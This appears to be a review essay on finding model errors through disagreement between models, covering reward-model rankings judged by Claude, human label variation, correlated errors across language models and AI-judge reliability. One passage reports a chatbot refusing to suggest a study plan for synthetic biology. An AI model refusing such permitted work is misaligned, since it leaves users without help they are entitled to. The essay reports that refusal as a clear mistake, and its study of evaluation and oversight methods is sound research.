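RewardBench 2 is an established test of reward models with a fixed set of questions covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions and other abilities. Luo and colleagues found that it ranked the ten reward models substantially differently from their competition. The most striking case was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which did much better on RewardBench 2 than in the competition, where it came last. Two other models from the same recent series came seventh and ninth in the competition, while an older Skywork model came first.

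Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed tests may overestimate how well a reward model handles unfamiliar cases. This is possible because developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally. But the two rankings also use different standards of correctness, and the judge's preferences could explain part of the change in ranking.

In one published example, the prompt is a question about what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide and that Disney filmmakers staged the famous scene. The second adds more about how the filmmakers did it and why lemming populations rise and fall. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the first answer 0.907 and the second 0.319, whereas ArmoRM scored the second slightly higher. Claude also chose the second, so the Skywork model lost this comparison.

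Luo and colleagues present this as a bias towards short answers, but they accept that the first answer is factually correct. Someone who wanted a quick reply might reasonably prefer it. Claude's instructions listed conciseness and depth among seven qualities to consider, and left Claude to balance them. In three of the five examples, Luo and colleagues criticise a Skywork V2 model for preferring a shorter answer. If this pattern is common, the V2 series may rank low largely because of a difference in preferred answer length.

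### Can Claude take the place of people?

To check their judge, Luo and colleagues had two other language models and three language technology researchers judge 200 of the selected pairs. They took the researchers' majority vote.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-4-Plus | Majority of three researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| GLM-4-Plus | | | 93.0% |

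Claude therefore differed from the researchers' majority on 11 of the 200 pairs. This is strong evidence that human judges would produce the same broad ranking. First and second place are 17 percentage points apart, so a few changed verdicts would hardly matter there. But models only one or two points apart, such as the fourth and fifth or the ninth and tenth, could easily swap places.

However, the overall figure doesn't show which reward models the 11 differences affected. If the mistakes were random, they would pull all ten scores slightly towards 50%. If Claude systematically preferred a certain style, the mistakes would mostly count against the reward models that dislike that style. Each reward model takes part in 40 cases in a balanced sample of 200, so in the extreme case where all 11 mistakes counted against one model, its score would be 27.5 percentage points too low. Agreement among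 the AI judges can't rule out such a preference, because they may all share it.

The experiment also has no noise ceiling, because it didn't have several people judge each pair. One verdict from Claude doesn't show whether people would be unanimous or evenly split, and Claude had to choose one answer every time, even if the two were equally good. The three researchers' majority vote has a similar limitation, because a 2 to 1 vote counts the same as 3 to 0.

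The high agreement suggests that most of these cases were fairly easy for people, even though the reward models disagreed. AI judges can do much worse when the choice is hard. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 25 machine learning experts compared research plans written by a model before and after training. Three experts judged each of 100 pairs of plans, with 45 minutes for each judgment, and all three agreed on only 33 pairs. Three AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, graded the plans under the same guidelines. Their majority vote had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers conclude that AI grading may be noisy for a single pair of plans but is still useful in aggregate.

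AI judges also disagree more when they have to interpret general rules. Zhang and colleagues used three evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check answers against OpenAI's rules. These two agreed on 72.4% of the answers, compared with 95.0% of the cases in the reward model study. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic and Gemini flagged 36.5%.

Other recent results are more favourable. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed only 56.0% of the time, while the AI judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to match a majority than a single person. A fairer test left out one person at a time and measured how well that person and the AI judge each matched everyone else. The AI judge did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of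 these comparisons. It was about as reliable on pairs it had previously rated as close as on pairs it had rated as clear.

It also helps to ask the judge a precise question. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked whether an answer broke a specific written rule. It agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. A question like "which response is better?" doesn't specify how much each quality should count.

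The choice of judge seems to affect exact scores more than rankings. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared several ways of getting a language model to reason about human rights cases. Different AI judges ranked these in the same order but gave them different scores, and the study warns against using an AI judge as a direct replacement for people. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) likewise notes, in its survey of earlier work, that even state-of-the-art judges deviate systematically from people. So the order of the ten models in the reward model competition is probably more trustworthy than a figure such as 24.9%.

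Letting the judge express doubt could also help. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave language models the option of answering "hard to say", and the models were less certain on questions where human annotators disagreed more. If Claude had been given this option, the researchers could have sent the doubtful cases to people.

People could have judged all the cases. Three researchers had already judged 200 pairs, and 450 pairs would have taken 1,350 judgments at three per pair, compared with the 16,500 that participants made in the sentence study. If the judge is a program, it is often practical to have it judge all 10,000 pairs, which would also show how the reward models do on ordinary cases.

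### Did training on the selected cases help?

Cases that expose errors might also help correct them. Luo and colleagues took a reward model based on ArmoRM and trained it further on the 4,500 selected pairs, using Claude's verdicts as the correct answers. They then tested it on RewardBench 2.

| Ability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.534 | 0.545 |
| Focus | 0.642 | 0.588 |
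| Mathematics | 0.516 | 0.561 |
| Following precise instructions | 0.366 | 0.381 |
| Safety | 0.780 | 0.764 |
| Ties | 0.570 | 0.641 |
| Overall, as published | 0.568 | 0.599 |

Four of the six scores improved and two fell. The published overall score rose by 3.1 points, but this doesn't fit the individual scores. They average 0.568 before training, which matches the published overall score, and 0.580 after. If the overall score is a simple average in both columns, the gain was 1.2 points.

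Even this gain may come from training on 4,500 more pairs with Claude's verdicts, regardless of how the researchers selected them. The study doesn't include a comparison with training on randomly selected pairs.

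## What if people disagree or there is no single right answer?

A disagreement between two models proves that at least one of them is wrong only if the question has a single correct answer. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) describes assuming a single answer as reasonable when people largely agree, as they do about the capital of Italy or whether a picture contains a bird. The assumption is less safe when people disagree, as they did on many of the controversial natural pairs in the sentence study.

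### Why people give different answers

People may guess or answer inconsistently. Someone who finds two sentences equally likely still has to pick one, and might pick the other a week later.

Different people may also consistently give different answers. For example, cricket fans may find a sentence about wickets more likely than one about home runs, while baseball fans choose the opposite.

A question may also have more than one reading. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. Two people who read it differently can both answer a question about it correctly.

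| Cause of the split | What would reveal it | What a model should predict | When two models can differ without fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing or inconsistency | The same people change their answers | About 50% for each answer | Each slightly prefers a different answer |
| Groups with settled views | The same people repeat their answers | Each group's answer, or the share of people who give it | Each predicts a different group |
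| Several readings | The split disappears when the question states which reading it means | The answer under each reading | Each answers a different reading |

A vote of 6 to 4 looks the same in all three cases. Asking the same people again would help to tell the cases apart, but Golan and colleagues asked each participant about each pair only once.

Chew and colleagues analysed data that did include a second round. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, four people judged whether one sentence follows from the other and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. A typical answer had about a 90% chance of being accepted. Acceptance varied somewhat more between judges (a variance of 1.16) than between items (0.94), and some people accepted each other's answers more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew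 and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people describe this task better than a single truth does. With only four people, however, one unusually strict judge could have had a large effect.

### A majority choice or a distribution?

When people divide, a model can predict the majority's choice or the share of people who make each choice. Accuracy rewards only the former. Suppose 50 of 100 people choose sentence 1, and compare two pairs of models:

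| | Predicted share for sentence 1 | Actual share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Model C | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Model D | 48% | 50% | 50% |

All four models have the same accuracy, but A and B are badly wrong about how people divide, while C and D are nearly right even though they also prefer opposite sentences. Strong disagreement between two models on a question that splits people evenly is therefore evidence against both, but only if their outputs are meant to predict the share of people who prefer each sentence, which raw sentence probabilities are not.

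*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats predicting the share of annotators who give each answer as a separate task from predicting the majority's answer. It scores models in two ways, because a model can identify which items people disagree on most and still underestimate how much they disagree.

### Do models disagree where people do?

If models disagree mainly about ambiguous items, a search for disagreement will collect questions that have no clear answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides evidence for this with text. In that study, 13 language models labelled texts that people had labelled in earlier studies. In the earlier studies where people's labels were more reliable, the models' average agreement with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also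 disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguity in the texts or the labelling instructions.

The pattern is weaker with images. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) tested eight models on images that people disagreed about, taken from CIFAR-10H (small photographs of objects) and FER+ (facial expressions). The models gave conflicting answers on only 21.6% of these images in CIFAR-10H and 53.5% in FER+, and agreed unanimously on the rest. The study attributes this to training with a single label per image, which gives a model no information about ambiguity. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a question has one answer.

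### What does the sentence task measure?

Golan and colleagues asked people which sentence they would be more likely to encounter, a question about frequency, and treated the answers as measuring acceptability on a single scale. A language model estimates how probable a sentence is in text like its training data. Frequency, acceptability and this probability are related but different.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain the relationship by separating the message from the way a sentence expresses it. In simplified form:

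p(sentence) = sum over possible messages of p(message) × p(sentence | message)

A speaker may express a message correctly or make a mistake, and the last term covers both. A sentence can therefore be improbable because few people would want to say it or because it contains an error. "He went to the store herself" is ungrammatical, but its message is more common than that of "Cordelia went to the store herself". A model that gives the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability may still have learned the rule. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

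When two English sentences had nearly the same message, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80% of the time. But when Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences, no score based on probability separated the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones well. The best reached about 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activations predict grammaticality better than its sentence probabilities do. So two models can disagree about probability even if both have learned the same grammar.

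Most controversial pairs contain two sentences with different meanings. The sentences about rust and Vernon Roche are both acceptable English, so we can learn little about grammar from GPT-2's failure on that pair.

Linguists often correct for sentence length and word frequency when predicting acceptability, as *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes. The usual score subtracts the log probability based on word frequencies alone, then divides by the sentence's length. After this correction, two models that disagree about which sentence is more probable can agree about which is more acceptable. Suppose model A's log probability is 5 higher for sentence 1, model B's is 3 higher for sentence 2, and the log probability based on word frequencies alone is 7 higher for sentence 1. If both models have learned roughly the same word frequencies, then after the subtraction both score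 sentence 2 higher, A by 2 and B by 10.

### People can be wrong about frequency

If the question is about frequency, a model could be right and the people wrong. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, asked 251 people which of two words was more frequent. The participants were right 76.6% of the time, and the researchers estimate that people distinguish only about four levels of word frequency.

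Li and Tamminga (2026), in *Validating explicit rating tasks for measuring pronunciation biases*, used a question close to the one in the sentence study. They asked people which pronunciation of a word, such as "working" or "workin'", they were more likely to hear in conversation with a friend. For 68 words, the answers correlated with recorded speech at only 0.315. A separate test put "was" before each word and asked people which form they would use, and the correlation was 0.49. People also tended to overestimate how often the standard pronunciation is used. However, the recordings came from interviews in Philadelphia between 1973 and 2010, so some participants may have described their own surroundings accurately. Li and Tamminga don't consider either the ratings or the recordings a perfect ground truth.

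Alderson (2007), in *Judging the frequency of English words*, similarly concluded that either educated native speakers judge frequency poorly or large text collections don't reflect what individuals encounter. *Normative Data of Dutch Idiomatic Expressions* supports the second possibility. People's judgments of how often idioms occur matched a large text collection poorly but were closely related to which idioms they knew.

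The reply to this objection is that the sentence study was designed to test how well models predict human judgment, including people's mistakes about frequency, so a model that estimated text frequency perfectly could still fail. This justifies ranking the models by how well they match people, but it also means that an "error" is only a mismatch with human judgment. The results don't show that GPT-2 is bad at estimating how often people write something. The objection matters most for pairs of ordinary sentences, since it is hard to believe that people are wrong about "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope".

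Human judgments may not fit on one scale. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that two synthetic sentences can be unacceptable in different ways, for example through different grammatical errors, and that people may weigh these inconsistently. In the worst case, most people could prefer the original sentence to synthetic sentence 1, sentence 1 to sentence 2, and sentence 2 to the original. A language model gives each sentence one number, so it can match at most two of these three preferences. The noise ceiling treats each pair separately, so it would not reveal this limit. There is no evidence that such cycles were common in the study, but researchers could look for them in its public data.

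### When the written rules conflict

Chatbot developers write specifications that set out how their models should behave. If a specification is incomplete or contradictory, a request may have no correct answer. Zhang and colleagues used disagreement between chatbots to look for these gaps and contradictions.

Researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other, including versions in which the user already leaned towards one of them. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, and the researchers selected a more varied set of 300,000 from them.

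Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and the researchers used this scale to score the real answers. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the request's two values gave the larger figure. They set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which twelve models reach if six score 1 and six score 4. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000.

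Zhang and colleagues used their check of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification to connect disagreement with faulty rules. All five models broke the rules on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If several quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, when a request for risky information might come from a legitimate researcher, refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions and helping breaks the safety rules.

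The examples make this explanation convincing for some requests, but the study doesn't count how many failures came from faulty rules. The 9.7% figure also depends heavily on using a majority vote of the three AI judges. If a single objection counts as a failure, it rises to 49.4%. The judges agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because they interpreted the rules differently. For example, one answer outlined a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established science made it unfactual.

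Contradictory rules don't explain all the disagreement. Some of it came from clear mistakes, such as a model refusing to suggest a study plan for synthetic biology. Some reflected differences between companies. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI models more often expressed efficiency. If people had to choose between two such answers, their votes might reflect their own values more than an error in either model.

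### When one text makes several arguments

US government agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, and some now use language models to sort the comments. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 comments about a proposed rule on which foods shops must stock to accept federal food assistance. The models had to identify whether each comment supported the rule and what its main argument was, first in their own words and then using 17 categories written by experts.

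| Result for each comment | Own words | Expert categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four models chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Models disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

On a sample of 150 comments, the models matched human labels for support or opposition more than 90% of the time, but that score did not reflect how differently they described the arguments. For example, when a convenience store worker complained that the requirements would make perishable food spoil, GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden" and Gemini labelled it "Inventory waste", both of which are reasonable.

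Najera and colleagues argue that the expert categories hide such differences without resolving them. But the question caused some of the disagreement, because it required one main argument even when a comment made several. Separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the comment mentions food waste, would usually have a single answer, so disagreement would again point to an error.

The study recommends recording which model produced each label instead of merging the labels by majority vote. It recommends that people then read the comments on which the models still disagree and decide which description suits their purpose. In a trial, one person labelled 40 comments independently, then saw the models' labels and could revise their own. The person changed 21 labels, and 9 of the new ones matched none of the models' original themes. Seeing the alternatives may have prompted a more careful reading,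 but the study didn't measure whether the new labels were better, or how many would have changed on a second reading alone.

This recommendation saves work only if people don't have to read every disputed comment. Even with the expert categories, the models disagreed in some way on 883 of the 1,260 comments. Limiting human review to comments with three or more themes or a dispute about support would leave 266 to read.

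## Which errors does disagreement miss?

A search for disagreement misses every mistake that both models make in the same way. Suppose two closely related models, A and B, answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 50 wrong:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 940 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 40 |

The search can find only the 20 questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. It skips the 940 that both answer correctly and the 40 that both get wrong. Those 40 are four-fifths of each model's errors.

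When questions have more than two possible answers, the number of errors that disagreement misses also depends on how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the published answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge. For each pair of models, it measures how often their answers match on questions both got wrong.

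| Test | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models, four options per question | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, mostly ten options | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline here, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two models with nothing in common might still choose the same one. But a search for disagreement misses a shared error whatever its cause.

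The most extreme case was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection. Both were wrong on roughly 3,100 of the 14,042 questions in the first test (about 22%), and they gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of them.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. They estimate that on the first test, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points.

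Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 81.3%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. (The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.) Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy.

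If this trend continues, then as models improve, searching for disagreement will expose a smaller share of their remaining errors. Both studies used models released by mid-2025, but more recent work also finds many shared errors. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, so comparing the four could not have exposed these errors.

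Comparing more models leaves fewer errors hidden. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. So on almost every question that any model got wrong, some other model disagreed with it. Voting couldn't make use of these disagreements because the correct answer was often in the minority, but a lawyer who judged the disputed questions could.

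Some figures make shared mistakes look more common than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The study defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By this definition, two forecasters who both gave a 70% chance to something that didn't happen would have the same error, 0.7, even if 70% was the best possible forecast. The correlation therefore partly reflects events that nobody could have predicted with certainty.

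### Similar models or hard questions?

Models may get the same questions wrong just because those questions are hard. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two models each answer all of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones correctly. Each is then 80% accurate, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4% of it (0.2 × 0.2). But all their errors fall in the hard half. Even if their errors are independent within that half, both are wrong on 16% of its questions (0.4 × 0.4), which is 8% of the whole test, twice as much.

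Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kind of data used in the two 2025 studies. To account for question difficulty, they applied item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement then shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

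However, the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the question looks hard, and its difficulty seems to explain the shared error. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this problem by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The models appeared almost unrelated until the researchers added other companies' models to the analysis, which revealed the correlation among them. For the 71-model test (72 models in their version), they conclude that it's impossible to tell from the data whether the models are unusually alike. On the larger test, they found groups of similar models that shared a developer or model family, which is better evidence of real similarity.

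Goel and colleagues had found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty didn't explain their trend. The dispute is therefore still open. It affects how to find the errors that a given pair of models shares, but not how many there are. If two models share errors because they were trained similarly, a model trained differently may expose them. If the questions are hard for every model, adding a different model will help much less.

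### Choosing an opponent

A weak model can expose more of a strong model's errors than a close relative can. Suppose we compare model A from the first table, which is wrong on 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with each of two other models. One is the close relative, and the other is wrong on 300 of the questions, but its errors are unrelated to A's.

| | Close relative | Weaker, unrelated model |
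|---|---|---|
| Errors shared with A | 40 | 15 |
| Disagreements for people to judge | 20 | 320 |
| A's errors among them | 10 | 35 |
| Share of disagreements that expose A | 50% | 11% |

Comparing A with the weaker model exposes 35 of A's 50 errors instead of 10, but people have to judge 16 times as many questions, and most of these reveal only the weaker model's mistakes. This is still better than judging random questions, only 5% of which would reveal an error by A.

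Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that separates the two things that matter in an opponent, its error rate and how closely its errors follow the other model's:

shared error rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The formula gives 4% for the close relative, where ρ is 0.79, and 1.5% for the weaker model, where ρ is 0.

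Choosing an opponent from another company or model family to lower ρ seems to bring only a small benefit. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, when models made rough numerical estimates, errors within a family were not distinguishably more alike than errors across families. Measuring two models' shared errors on a sample of questions with known answers is therefore safer than assuming that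 models from different companies or families make different errors.

Golan and colleagues showed that much weaker models could expose errors in the strong models in the sentence study. A weaker model only has to give a low probability to a sentence that people also dislike, even if it models English poorly in general.

A weak opposing model also rejects harmless sentences. When the search looked for a sentence that the 3-gram model would reject and RoBERTa would accept, it changed "I need to see how this played out" to "I wait to see how it shakes out". Accepting that sentence is not a serious error. A model that only counts short word sequences also tends to accept nonsense made of familiar sequences, so disagreement with it is a poor way to find a stronger model's errors of that kind.

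Shared errors can also distort the verdict when the judge is a language model. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If Claude judged a comparison of reward models, it could likewise favour those that share its mistakes.

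### Do errors on unusual inputs matter?

Controversial stimuli are extreme cases by design. Reznik and colleagues, for example, ran their image search eight times for each combination of classifiers and labels, then kept the three images that produced the strongest disagreement. Scores on these images don't measure how often a classifier would fail on a user's photographs.

To estimate an ordinary error rate as well, researchers could ask people to judge random samples of both the disagreements and the agreements. Suppose two models disagree on 15.5% of random sentence pairs, the average in the sentence study. If people find that model A is wrong on 40% of the sampled disagreements and 10% of the sampled agreements, its overall error rate is about

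0.155 × 0.40 + 0.845 × 0.10 = 14.7%

In this invented example, the other model shares more than half of A's errors. The estimate requires random samples, so it wouldn't work with only the most extreme disagreements.

Errors on strange sentences may have no practical importance. GPT-2 rates "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" too highly, for example, but hardly anyone will ever write it. Golan and colleagues reply that such sentences test generalisation, because a model must predict which changes to an ordinary sentence will make people reject it.

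This reply is convincing when researchers treat a model as a theory of how people process language, since a theory should also hold for unfamiliar cases, but less so when someone is choosing a model to summarise emails. Even in practical uses, rare inputs can matter if another program searches for them, as happens when developers train a chatbot to maximise a reward model's score. The objection is also weaker for the natural pairs, because people wrote those sentences.

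Golan and colleagues suggest using a strong language model to keep the search within a particular kind of text, such as film reviews or medical questions. This would make the stimuli more relevant to how a model is used. They warn that this approach is harder than it sounds, because their results show that language models accept sentences people find unnatural.

### Should models or experimenters choose the stimuli?

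In *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design*, Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues (2024) set out both sides of this question for brain research. Their main argument for letting models choose the stimuli is efficiency. There are infinitely many possible stimuli, and the models' predictions show which ones would best distinguish between the models. They also argue that experimenters' choices reflect their expectations, which can be wrong. For example, many researchers expected the brain to process grammar and meaning in separate places because linguistic theory separates them, but later studies did not support this.

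They argue for sentences designed by experimenters partly because the results are easier to interpret. If a researcher changes one feature of a sentence and nothing else, the result is evidence about that feature. But a controversial sentence may differ from its partner in grammar, topic and word frequency at once. Experimenters can also include rare constructions that reveal how language works but that a model trained to produce likely text would seldom generate.

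Tuckute and colleagues warn that stimuli chosen using models are limited by those models. Researchers may keep refining existing models instead of discovering better ones, or ignore something that none of the models represents. In vision research, for example, using models that process still images could lead researchers to neglect how sight works over time. They suggest that experimenters' intuition is more useful early in the study of a topic, and that models can replace it once they are good enough to make precise predictions.

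Golan and colleagues point out that tests based on linguistic theory may miss failures that nobody expected. A search for disagreement can find those failures, but not errors that its models share. For example, all six of the Yi and SmolLM models usually failed the hardest sentences about possible and impossible events, which researchers had written to test a specific suspicion.

### Contradictions within a model

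Some shared errors are detectable without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same claim with "larger" instead of "smaller". Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error without disagreeing.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of these, both also accept the true claim, so both have certainly made an error. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their answers look the same as those of two models that are right. In the experiments, checking whether models accepted both claims exposed 30% to 78% of the errors they shared in their written answers, after a correction for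 their tendency to say yes.

The check finds only inconsistent mistakes, so it becomes less useful as models become more consistent. It also can't be applied directly to sentence probabilities, because a model gives each sentence a single number and therefore always ranks any two sentences in the same order.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to identify shared errors using the models' internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kinds of claims it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new kinds. The detector could help people decide which agreements to check first, but they would still need to check them.

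### Comparing one model directly with people

Model metamers need no second model at all. In their 2023 study, Feather and colleagues created these artificial images and sounds in roughly this way:

1. Choose a natural input, such as a photograph of a dog, and a layer of the network.
2. Adjust an artificial image until the layer responds to it almost exactly as it does to the photograph.
3. Ask people what the artificial image shows.

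If the match is close enough, the later layers will also respond the same way, so the network will classify the metamer as a dog. If people can't recognise a dog in it, the network is treating two images as equivalent even though people find them very different. The test reveals this mistake even if other networks make it too, because it compares the network only with people.

According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the study tested more than a dozen image networks. People could recognise some metamers made from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people identified them at close to chance. Metamers from two networks that recognise spoken words gave a similar result. Adversarial training helped more than the other remedies tested, but didn't close the gap between people and the networks.

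Many of these errors were specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) created images that matched the activations of several networks, switching between the networks every few steps. With a suitable procedure, even metamers from late layers looked natural and recognisable. This suggests that a second network would have exposed many of the failures. The result is encouraging for controversial images, but it doesn't show that errors differ as much between language models.

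Metamers reveal inputs that a network treats as the same and people treat as different, but they don't reveal the reverse, such as two nearly identical photographs that a network classifies differently. Creating metamers also requires access to the network's internal activations, which companies rarely provide for commercial models.

### Questions that people find easy

People can also supply the correct answers before the test, if the questions are easy enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 such questions. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

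The researchers identified 23 basic skills from widely shared social media posts about models' elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a model's failure seem absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. A question that all five models got wrong in the same way would qualify, but a search for disagreement among them would miss it.

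The questions reflect failures that people had already noticed or could imagine, and a question qualified if one model got it wrong once. Because the researchers chose questions that models had failed, the scores don't measure how often models err in ordinary use.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on the questions, which they grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, but all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. The test therefore found little that the best models always get wrong. It mostly exposed unreliable answers, which researchers can also find by asking one model the same question several times and checking whether its answers disagree.
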